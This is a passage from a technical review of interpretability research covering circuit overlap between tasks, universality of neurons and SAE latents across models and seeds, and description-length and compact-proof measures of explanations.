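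| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Median reuse across inputs | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent across inputs, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage to a task as ablating its own. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but the neurons that recur across inputs are only a small part of what the model uses on each example. Ablating by replacing activity with its average instead of zero gave similar results.

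A gap near zero does not prove that two tasks use the same mechanism, because both ablations may do too much damage for any difference to show. The EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks and include nearly all 26 in each model, and few tasks could be performed without them. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because smaller ablations were not specific either. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that one task's circuit contained and another's did not, accuracy fell about as much on other tasks as on the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

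Neuron reuse may be low partly because the content of the prompts varies. Li and Subramani repeated the tests with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and found them about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent. For IOI, 256 latents recurred in at least half the examples, and ablating them left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the most important tenth of the latents on each example cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from one example to the next. A fixed list of latents or neurons can therefore miss a method that the model applies to different names each time.

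The scoring method mattered even more than the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits of equal size with these overlaps share 37% and 72% of their components, respectively. Two papers that study the same task may therefore find quite different circuits if they use different scoring methods.

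Li and Subramani also offer a more favorable reading of the overlap. Models may develop general machinery that serves many behaviors, which may be part of why they can handle new situations. In that case, the overlap is a finding about the model, and the shared parts are worth studying for themselves. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six task circuits. One of these heads mostly attended to the start of the text, which often means that a head is idle. Another attended to digits in addition problems and to names in IOI sentences, which looks like a general way of finding the relevant words.

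The favorable reading helps with coverage only if someone can describe what the shared parts do. That seems feasible for a head that finds relevant words. It seems harder for an MLP block, which in these models contains thousands of neurons, because different tasks mostly use different neurons. Neuron circuits for any two tasks had almost no overlap, except for the two halves of ARC. This objection applies less to the reuse that Merullo and colleagues found, because they left MLP blocks out of their comparison and tested what the shared heads do.

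### Different circuits, same mechanism

Like high overlap, low overlap can be uninformative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were in the model's training data. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. The words came from four frequency bands, plus a mixed condition. The researchers used ACDC to extract circuits three times per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

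In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.366, but two circuits from the same band overlapped hardly more, at 0.385. Most of the difference between circuits therefore comes from the extraction rather than from how the model handles rare and common words. When several routes through the network can do the same job, ACDC has to drop some of them, and tiny differences in the data can determine which.

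Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested what the differing connections do. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others. The second gain divided by the first, which they call transfer efficiency, was 97%. In the smallest model, which was poor at the task, it was 81%. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

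To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to recall an answer memorized in training. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules.

| | Rare and common words, Pythia 1.4B | Copying and recall, six small models |
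|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Chance overlap | about 0.014 | 0.141 |
| Transfer efficiency | 97% | −6% |

The chance level of 0.014 comes from the formula above, since these circuits keep about 2.8% of the connections. The table suggests that a Jaccard index is better read on a scale from chance (0%) to its practical maximum (100%), which is the overlap between two extractions under the same conditions and can be far below 1. On this scale, the circuits for rare and common words reach 95%, and those for copying and recall reach 11%. The raw values, 0.366 and 0.211, make the two cases look much more alike.

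Unsurprisingly, a model copies rare and common words by the same method. The experiment matters because comparing circuits alone would have suggested different methods. However, it cannot rule out small differences. With resample ablation, the added connections helped their own band slightly more than the others. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation, but the three larger models could barely do the task in that case.

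Comparing whole components can hide this variation, because two circuits can contain the same heads but need very different connections. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions achieved only 12% accuracy on their own. Also leaving on every other outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy by 85 points.

Circuits that overlap can also differ in function. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared circuits for parsing arithmetic expressions with circuits for parsing sentences. Grouping circuits by overlap sometimes put the two kinds together, but neither kind could do the other's task.

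Even the rule for breaking ties between equally scored components can change how much two circuits appear to overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs, then compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero. The top ten attention heads from each model overlapped strongly when ties were broken by a fixed rule, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. For example, if 30 heads tie for ten places in both models, always taking the first ten on the list gives an overlap of 1, while choosing at random gives about 0.2. For groups of connections, the overlap between the two models was low, and sometimes close to the random baseline.

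Sheng and Fu also looked at proofs that combine several rules. The models that reinforcement learning improved most on these proofs had the largest share of components outside the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these extra components in a sparse model hurt performance on the combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule ones. If this holds more widely, a catalogue of circuits for simple tasks would also need to include the components that combine them.

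### Predicting behavior from shared circuits

A more practical test of reuse is whether it predicts what a model will do. Researchers can choose components on one task and ablate the same ones on another, which avoids comparing two separately chosen circuits. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose eight heads in Pythia 410M using prompts made of repeated symbols. They then ablated these heads while the model read short reports and judged which of two claims had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. The heads matter for both kinds of prompt, but even among the symbol prompts, heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols sometimes worked badly for another.

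Overlap can also help predict whether a skill carries over to a new format. Language models solve "44 + 22 =" far more reliably than the same problem in words. To find out why, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits, English, Spanish and Italian in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. The median accuracy for digits was 87.4%. For each format, they took the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's answers, right or wrong, and measured their overlap with the neurons for digits.

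| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Chance overlap for circuits of this size is 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. Models also performed better on the formats with more overlap, and for English and Spanish, the models with more overlap were more accurate.

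The circuit for digits also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. When a problem in words barely engaged the circuit, the answer was almost always wrong, and when it engaged the circuit strongly, the answer was more likely, though not certain, to be right. To check whether these neurons affect the answer, de Varda and colleagues ran each model on a problem with its plus and minus signs swapped, then restored the neurons' activity from the original problem. This moved the model back toward its original answer, generally more strongly on problems it could solve.

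The measured overlap between circuits depends partly on how many neurons each circuit includes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. The overlap among all three was highest for a small set of top-ranked neurons and fell as the circuits grew. Since chance overlap rises with circuit size, this decline suggests that the three formats share a small core of neurons and that lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

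These results do not establish that low overlap causes the errors, because the errors could also lower the overlap. De Varda and colleagues built each circuit from the model's own answers, so the Italian circuit mostly reflects how the model produces wrong ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit built only from digit problems that the model got wrong did not predict accuracy in the other formats. When the researchers fixed the share of right answers at 80% in every format, each format's circuit predicted accuracy in all the others, so differences in accuracy do not explain all of the link between the formats.

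A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about the next token, predicts whether an answer is right as well as or better than circuit engagement does. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness for English and 20.4% for Spanish, while engagement of the digit circuit explained 11.0% and 5.3%. The circuit measure added information beyond uncertainty, and it matched or beat classifiers trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activity. But it shows only that two formats engage the same neurons. De Varda and colleagues have not identified the calculation those neurons perform, and they have no theory of when the link between overlap and accuracy should hold.

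## Comparing features and circuits across models

When tasks within one model share mechanisms, the explanation of that model gets shorter. If separately trained models also share mechanisms, one explanation could apply to many models. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that models do share them, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Under strong universality, all models with similar training develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models draw on the same family of solutions, but which of those solutions a given model develops depends on chance.

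If the strong version held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and look up each new model's circuits in it. If only the weak version held, they would have to inspect every new model but would know what to look for. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if neither held, researchers should put their effort into automated methods rather than spend much manual labor on the details of any one model.

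Showing that features are universal does not increase how much of any one model's behavior they explain. For example, a set of features could recur in ten models and account for 20% of each model's behavior, leaving the other 80% unexplained.

### How researchers measure likeness

Two models can be similar in their outputs, the steps they follow, the information they represent or their individual components, and similarity in one respect is weak evidence of similarity in the others. Models can also differ in many ways, such as size or training data, but Gurnee and colleagues varied only the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. They regard this as the smallest possible change, so agreement between seeds gives a rough upper limit on agreement between models that differ more.

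One method is to run both models on the same text and correlate the activity of every neuron (or latent) in one model with that of every neuron (or latent) in the other. A strong correlation means the two neurons or latents respond to the same tokens. They may still have different effects on the output, or respond differently to rare inputs that hardly affect the correlation. The method also cannot match a feature that one model stores in a single neuron and the other spreads over twenty, and it is hard to apply to models that split text into tokens differently.

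Researchers usually compare two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model by measuring the cosine similarity between their latents' directions. They then match latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. One-to-one pairing misses cases where a latent in one dictionary corresponds to a combination of several in the other. Comparing directions also fails for separately trained models, because each can orient its residual stream differently. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from different seeds learn the same features only in the sense that some rotation lines them up. But a rotation of a 512-dimensional space has about 131,000 free parameters, so a match is weak evidence unless it also holds for features that weren't used to choose the rotation.

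Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing how sets of features are arranged. If the features for "king" and "queen" are close together in both models, the directions they point in each model do not matter. But a high similarity score does not mean that every feature has a counterpart in the other model, and the score can depend heavily on which features are compared.

### Heads and neurons that recur

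The best-known recurring component is the induction head, which earlier researchers found in many language models. Gurnee and colleagues also mention successor heads, which map a token such as "Monday" to the next one in its sequence. These findings show that certain types of component are common, but researchers would need a count to learn how many of a model's other components have counterparts in other models.

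Gurnee and colleagues made such a count for neurons, using five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and calculated

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with any neuron − best correlation with any random mixture of neurons)

The random mixtures show how good the best match would be if individual neurons had no special status. With a threshold of 0.5, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in one GPT-2 medium model counted as universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists.

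The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Many respond to one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to topics such as medicine. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, reports that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them significantly raised the loss.

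A figure of 1 to 4% is strong evidence against strong universality for neurons. It is much weaker evidence against universal features, since with superposition two models could store the same feature across different neurons. Although few neurons matched one to one, all five GPT-2 medium models showed a similar, more abstract pattern across layers. In the second half of the network, neurons that promote a group of related tokens became steadily more common until near the end, where neurons that suppress such groups outnumbered them.

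### Networks that learn group operations

The two versions of universality are easier to separate on a task whose possible solutions are all known. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group. One example is addition modulo 113, where the network reads a and b and has to output a + b, starting again from zero after 112. Another is combining two rearrangements of five objects into one.

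For the clock, a network can represent the number a as a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Applying the rotations for a and b in turn gives the rotation for a + b. The network then scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is the right answer. There are 56 essentially different choices of k, and a network can use several and add up their scores. Other groups work similarly, with larger matrices in place of rotations. Each group has a finite list of basic ways to express its elements as matrices, which mathematicians call irreducible representations. Each representation gives a separate circuit.

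Chughtai and colleagues closely examined one network trained on permutations of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Using only the part of the logits explained by these two reduced the test loss by 70%, so the unexplained part was not improving the network's predictions.

They then repeated the analysis on seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination. All 56 networks used the same general method but learned different representations. In 50 further runs on the five-object task, most networks learned two representations, some learned more, and one representation never appeared. The order of learning also varied. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks, although they had more parameters. The networks didn't reliably learn the simplest representations.

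These results support weak universality. Someone who had studied one network would know how the others work but could be wrong about which circuits they contain. This still saves a lot of effort. For the clock, one description of the method and a list of 56 values of k cover every network of this kind, so a researcher only has to find which values a new network uses. Researchers can derive the complete list of solutions mathematically for these networks, but nobody has such a list for predicting natural text. Researchers have since used group-operation networks to test explanations by formal proof.

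### Feature spaces in different language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a weaker kind of similarity in real language models. They ran two models on the same text and paired each SAE latent in one with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most with it. They then discarded duplicates, pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and pairs whose latents had no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each most strongly. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

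They scored how similarly the remaining latents are arranged in the two models, using two measures that are unaffected by rotation. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) keeps the main directions of each space, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two, and averages their correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) lists the distances between all latents in each model and correlates the two lists.

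Lan and colleagues measured an SVCCA of 0.70 between latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. RSA was lower, at 0.195, but random pairing gave only 0.0004. Between late layers of two Llama 3 models, SVCCA was 0.3 after filtering removed 93% of the pairs. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model was not significantly similar to any layer it was compared with.

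Lan and colleagues also compared latents for particular subjects:

| Subject and models | Pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA with shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, Pythia 70M and 160M | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Countries, Pythia 70M and 160M | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Emotions, Pythia 70M and 160M | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Countries, Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 (difference not significant) |

The shuffled scores rise as the number of pairs falls, because small sets are easier to line up by chance. The highest scores in the table therefore overstate the similarity somewhat, but chance explains only a small part of those in the Pythia rows.

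Random pairing is a lenient control because any real correspondence will beat it. Beating it shows that the pairs carry information, but not how much of the two spaces is alike. The filtering also selects latents that respond to the same words, and it raised the scores considerably. In addition, the models in each comparison come from the same family. The study therefore supports only the claim that related models arrange a minority of their latents in similar ways, and Lan and colleagues describe their findings in terms of similar subspaces and "weakly universal" features.

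### Whether sharing depends on the task or the model

If two models both reuse neurons across tasks, the amount of reuse could depend on the tasks or on the model. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tested this on Python and Rust with two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use the concept and 50 that contain its keyword without using the concept, for instance in a comment. A concept's circuit consists of the neurons that are active whenever the model reads the concept but not when it reads the keyword alone.

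The two models had largely similar rankings of concepts by their share of concept-specific neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, this share peaked later in Qwen, around layers 17 to 19 of 28, than in DeepSeek, around layers 6 to 7 of 32.

Wilam then measured how many neurons each model shares between equivalent Python and Rust concepts. DeepSeek shared 39% on average and Qwen 20%, but the concepts ranked similarly in both models. Both shared the most neurons for loops and the fewest for function definitions, and Wilam's figures give a rank correlation of 0.79 across all seven pairs of concepts. The ranking therefore seems to depend mostly on the task, and the overall amount of sharing mostly on the model.

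This answer is tentative because it rests on only two models, and part of the difference may come from the method. Wilam counted a neuron as active above the same fixed threshold in both models. If more neurons pass it in one model, that model's circuits will overlap more by chance. Wilam also recorded the outputs of the MLP blocks rather than the neurons inside them, and the coordinates of those outputs have no special status. Ablation tests covered only Qwen on Python, where four concepts clearly passed and "break" failed.

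Even so, the result suggests that a list of concepts to look for may transfer from one model to another, but a probe or edit at a particular layer probably won't.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

SAE latents from two models can differ because the models differ, or because separately trained SAEs learn different latents even from the same model. To isolate the second cause, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

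SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained with different seeds on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, had 42% of their latents in common. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B had only 30% in common. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, and on average 35% of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and their fitted curve levels off above zero.

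Latents without a match were often harder to describe, but some were easy to interpret. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

Dictionaries agreed less when they were larger or had more active latents per token, and more when they were trained longer. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation strength agreed more than TopK SAEs. Sharing a random seed can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Google's earlier Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, which probably inflated the previously reported agreement between neighboring layers.

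Measured agreement also depends on the criterion. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the nearest latent, which is a loose score. It also reports the share of latents whose nearest neighbor has a similarity above 0.7, and the stricter count that Paulo and Belrose used. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring independent runs with unlimited data to yield nearly the same directions and the same latent strengths on each input. It notes that the strengths are often unstable even where the directions seem fairly stable.

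### No canonical set of units

Changing the dictionary size raises a related problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents, and ran some of the tests on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

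To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they inserted latents from a larger one. Adding a latent with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed some information. When they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a latent that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding a latent that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

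To test whether latents could be split into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 entries. A latent for Albert Einstein split into entries for science, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

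The sparsity requirement helps explain why larger SAEs learn latents for combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately. A small SAE can learn six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one per combination, and use only one at a time. The larger SAE is sparser, although the smaller one matches the model better.

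The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain more than its parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results show that a larger SAE is unlikely to find them, and they recommend choosing an SAE size that suits the task.

### What stable and unstable latents contribute

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked whether the latents that change between seeds matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

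| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with strength penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

On average, a latent in the main setting reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the test ignores the encoder, and the model and dictionary size also differ. The table shows that a better reconstruction can come with a less reproducible dictionary. Even after training on ten billion tokens, about 8% of the latents were still unstable.

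Unstable latents contributed little to the model's predictions. They are active less often and less strongly than stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to explained variance and loss. Unstable latents also tend to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

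As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but a language model could still write descriptions that predicted the activity of many latents. Measuring reproducibility therefore revealed a failure that this test of interpretability missed.

The unstable latents still share some structure across seeds. Those from each seed occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable latents do, and their main directions also fit the unstable latents from other seeds well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a synthetic example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and nearly every run recovered them. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and the latents for them reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Two directions are enough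 to describe a plane, so SAEs can divide it up in many ways that work about equally well.

In GPT-2 itself, the region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap substantially, since a random direction has about 60% of its squared length in any fixed 450-dimensional subspace. The synthetic example shows that the proposed cause is possible but, as Gerasimov and colleagues concede, not that it explains every unstable latent.

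### Good scores without matching latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have similar coverage scores even when their latents differ. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly the same loss recovered as training on 500 million, but the latents matched far less well. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents matched the 500-million-token reference under the strict criterion after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

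Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the latents, so the small dictionary had some relation to the reference. But many of these pairs were only loosely similar. In another type of SAE, for example, a latent for medical words had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The 29% is hard to judge without knowing the match rate between two full 500-million-token runs, which Paulo and Belrose's results suggest could be far below 100%. However, two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different seeds, so the match rates may be higher than they would be for independent runs.

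### A stable core or one coordinate system among several

One could conclude that only the stable latents are real, because they carry most of the predictive signal, have more meaningful descriptions, and mostly disappear when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the most reproducible latents of several runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

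But a latent can be stable without being a unit that the model uses. Every run has the same training objective and therefore the same biases. If the sparsity requirement favors a "blue square" latent, all runs may learn it, even if the model stores color and shape separately. ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible in the table above but also explain the least variance. A latent with a small average effect can still be important, because a rare feature can be decisive when it occurs. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their rebuilt dictionaries further, some latents moved toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions were useful.

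The alternative is to treat a dictionary as one of several valid coordinate systems for the same representation. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, takes this view of its SAEs. Their matched latents had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the study's measure of how localized the causal effects are stayed stable across separately trained networks.

The reading that all coordinate systems are equally good fits the unstable latents well, but it cannot explain why half of the latents in the main GPT-2 experiment returned in at least 95% of runs. A mixture of the two readings fits better. Researchers have some reason to study stable latents one by one, provided they also test what those latents do in the model. Unstable latents are better studied as a group, through the region they span. It is less clear which approach suits the 38% of latents in that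 experiment that were neither stable nor unstable.

In coverage measurements, the choice of seed affects claims about particular latents more than it affects reconstruction scores. The number of latents in a circuit, their labels and the paths between them may all change with the dictionary. Negative findings are especially fragile, because a latent missing from one dictionary might have appeared with another seed. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the stability of latents across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, although training several dictionaries takes several times as much compute.

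## Measuring an explanation by how much it compresses

Separately trained dictionaries can reconstruct a layer about equally well with different latents, so a coverage score gives little reason to prefer one of them. Some researchers add another criterion: a good explanation should shorten the description of whatever it explains. The total description length has two parts:

total = bits to state the explanation + bits to specify what it leaves open

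An invented example shows how the two parts trade off. A model answers yes or no to a set of prompts, giving each answer about half the time. Without an explanation, recording its answers takes one bit per prompt. A 60-bit rule predicts 95% of the answers, and a 400-bit rule predicts 99%. Specifying the exceptions takes about another 0.29 bits per prompt for the short rule and 0.08 for the long one.

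| | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Short rule and its exceptions | 346 bits | 2,924 bits |
| Long rule and its exceptions | 481 bits | 1,208 bits |

The short rule gives the smaller sum on 1,000 prompts and the long one does on 10,000, because the extra detail has to save more bits across the prompts than it takes to state. The sum also gives a giant lookup table no advantage over listing the behavior directly, since the table predicts all of the behavior but takes as many bits to state as the behavior itself.

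### Counting the bits in an SAE

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for transmitting a layer's activity. The sender transmits the decoder once, then lists the active latents and their strengths for each token, and the receiver rebuilds the activity from these. The lists grow with the amount of text but the decoder does not, so the lists dominate on a large dataset. With k of n latents active and B bits for each strength, they take at most about

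bits per token = k × (B + log₂ n)

because naming one of n latents takes log₂ n bits.

One released SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active per token. Identifying the active latents and giving each one's strength at 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 coordinates directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favors the SAE because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

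At the other extreme, a dictionary could contain a separate latent for every possible 128-token input, so that each input activates only one. Ayonrinde and colleagues give this dictionary a description length of 13,993 bits per token, but they appear to have multiplied two quantities that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits per token. The SAE's description is still shorter, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10.

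Even that advantage depends on what the dictionary has to cover. If it needs entries only for a billion recorded activity vectors, naming an entry takes about 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. This lookup table takes more bits than the SAE only when the total includes the decoder, because storing each entry takes 5,376 bits, as much as sending the activity itself. The decoder of the GPT-2 SAE, spread over the same billion tokens, adds about 0.13 bits per token. Leaving out the decoder therefore changes the total little for ordinary SAEs, but it makes the lookup table, which the method is supposed to rule out, appear to compress better than an SAE.

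### Where sparsity and description length disagree

Selecting for sparsity alone leads to ever larger dictionaries of more specific latents and, in the limit, to an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent. Description length also includes the bits needed to identify an entry in the dictionary, which increase with its size. Ayonrinde and colleagues work through two cases in which these criteria give different results.

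In the "blue square" case, a separate latent for a combination of properties makes the SAE sparser. If a layer represents two properties, A and B, an SAE can learn either one latent for each property or three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". If each latent is either on or off, its description length is its entropy, the smallest average number of bits that can transmit its state. The figures below assume that A and B each occur on 10% of tokens.

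| Tokens with both A and B | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 active, 0.938 bits | 0.19 active, 0.954 bits |
| 8% (A and B strongly linked) | 0.20 active, 0.938 bits | 0.12 active, 0.685 bits |

A separate latent for a combination of features saves bits only if the combination is common enough. So a "blue square" latent is justified if blue things in the data are usually square, and wasteful if color and shape vary independently.

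The other case is a category within a category. For example, an ordinary SAE might learn separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together. A code could instead transmit whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. This always takes fewer bits, although it is less sparse because every bird now activates two latents. The difference can be tiny. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the code length falls from 0.573 to 0.569 bits per token.

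To test the approach, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, varying the number of latents and how many were active. They kept only SAEs with the same reconstruction error, rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, and computed each SAE's description length. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned dots and small fragments, while wide SAEs with few active latents learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

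Strokes are what most people would call the parts of a digit, so the result is encouraging. But the researchers judged the latents by eye, on a dataset where people already know what a sensible part looks like. They have no comparable knowledge of what the parts of a language model's activity should be. Besides considering description length, they require that a person be able to understand each latent separately, so that understanding several together takes nothing more than understanding each one. This excludes decoders that combine latents in complicated ways, even if such decoders compress better.

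### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures compression by how much an explanation shortens a proof. In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure that compression.

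They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. All of them used the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies the number it attends to into the output.

Each proof establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy. It consists of a program that computes the bound from the weights and an argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Two such programs require no understanding of the model. One returns 0%, which is always a valid lower bound, and the other runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs.

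An explanation allows a proof in between. For example, because attention forms a weighted average, the "cubic" proof can show that the model is right on a sequence of four numbers by checking simpler sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the program can reuse many intermediate results. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

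| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
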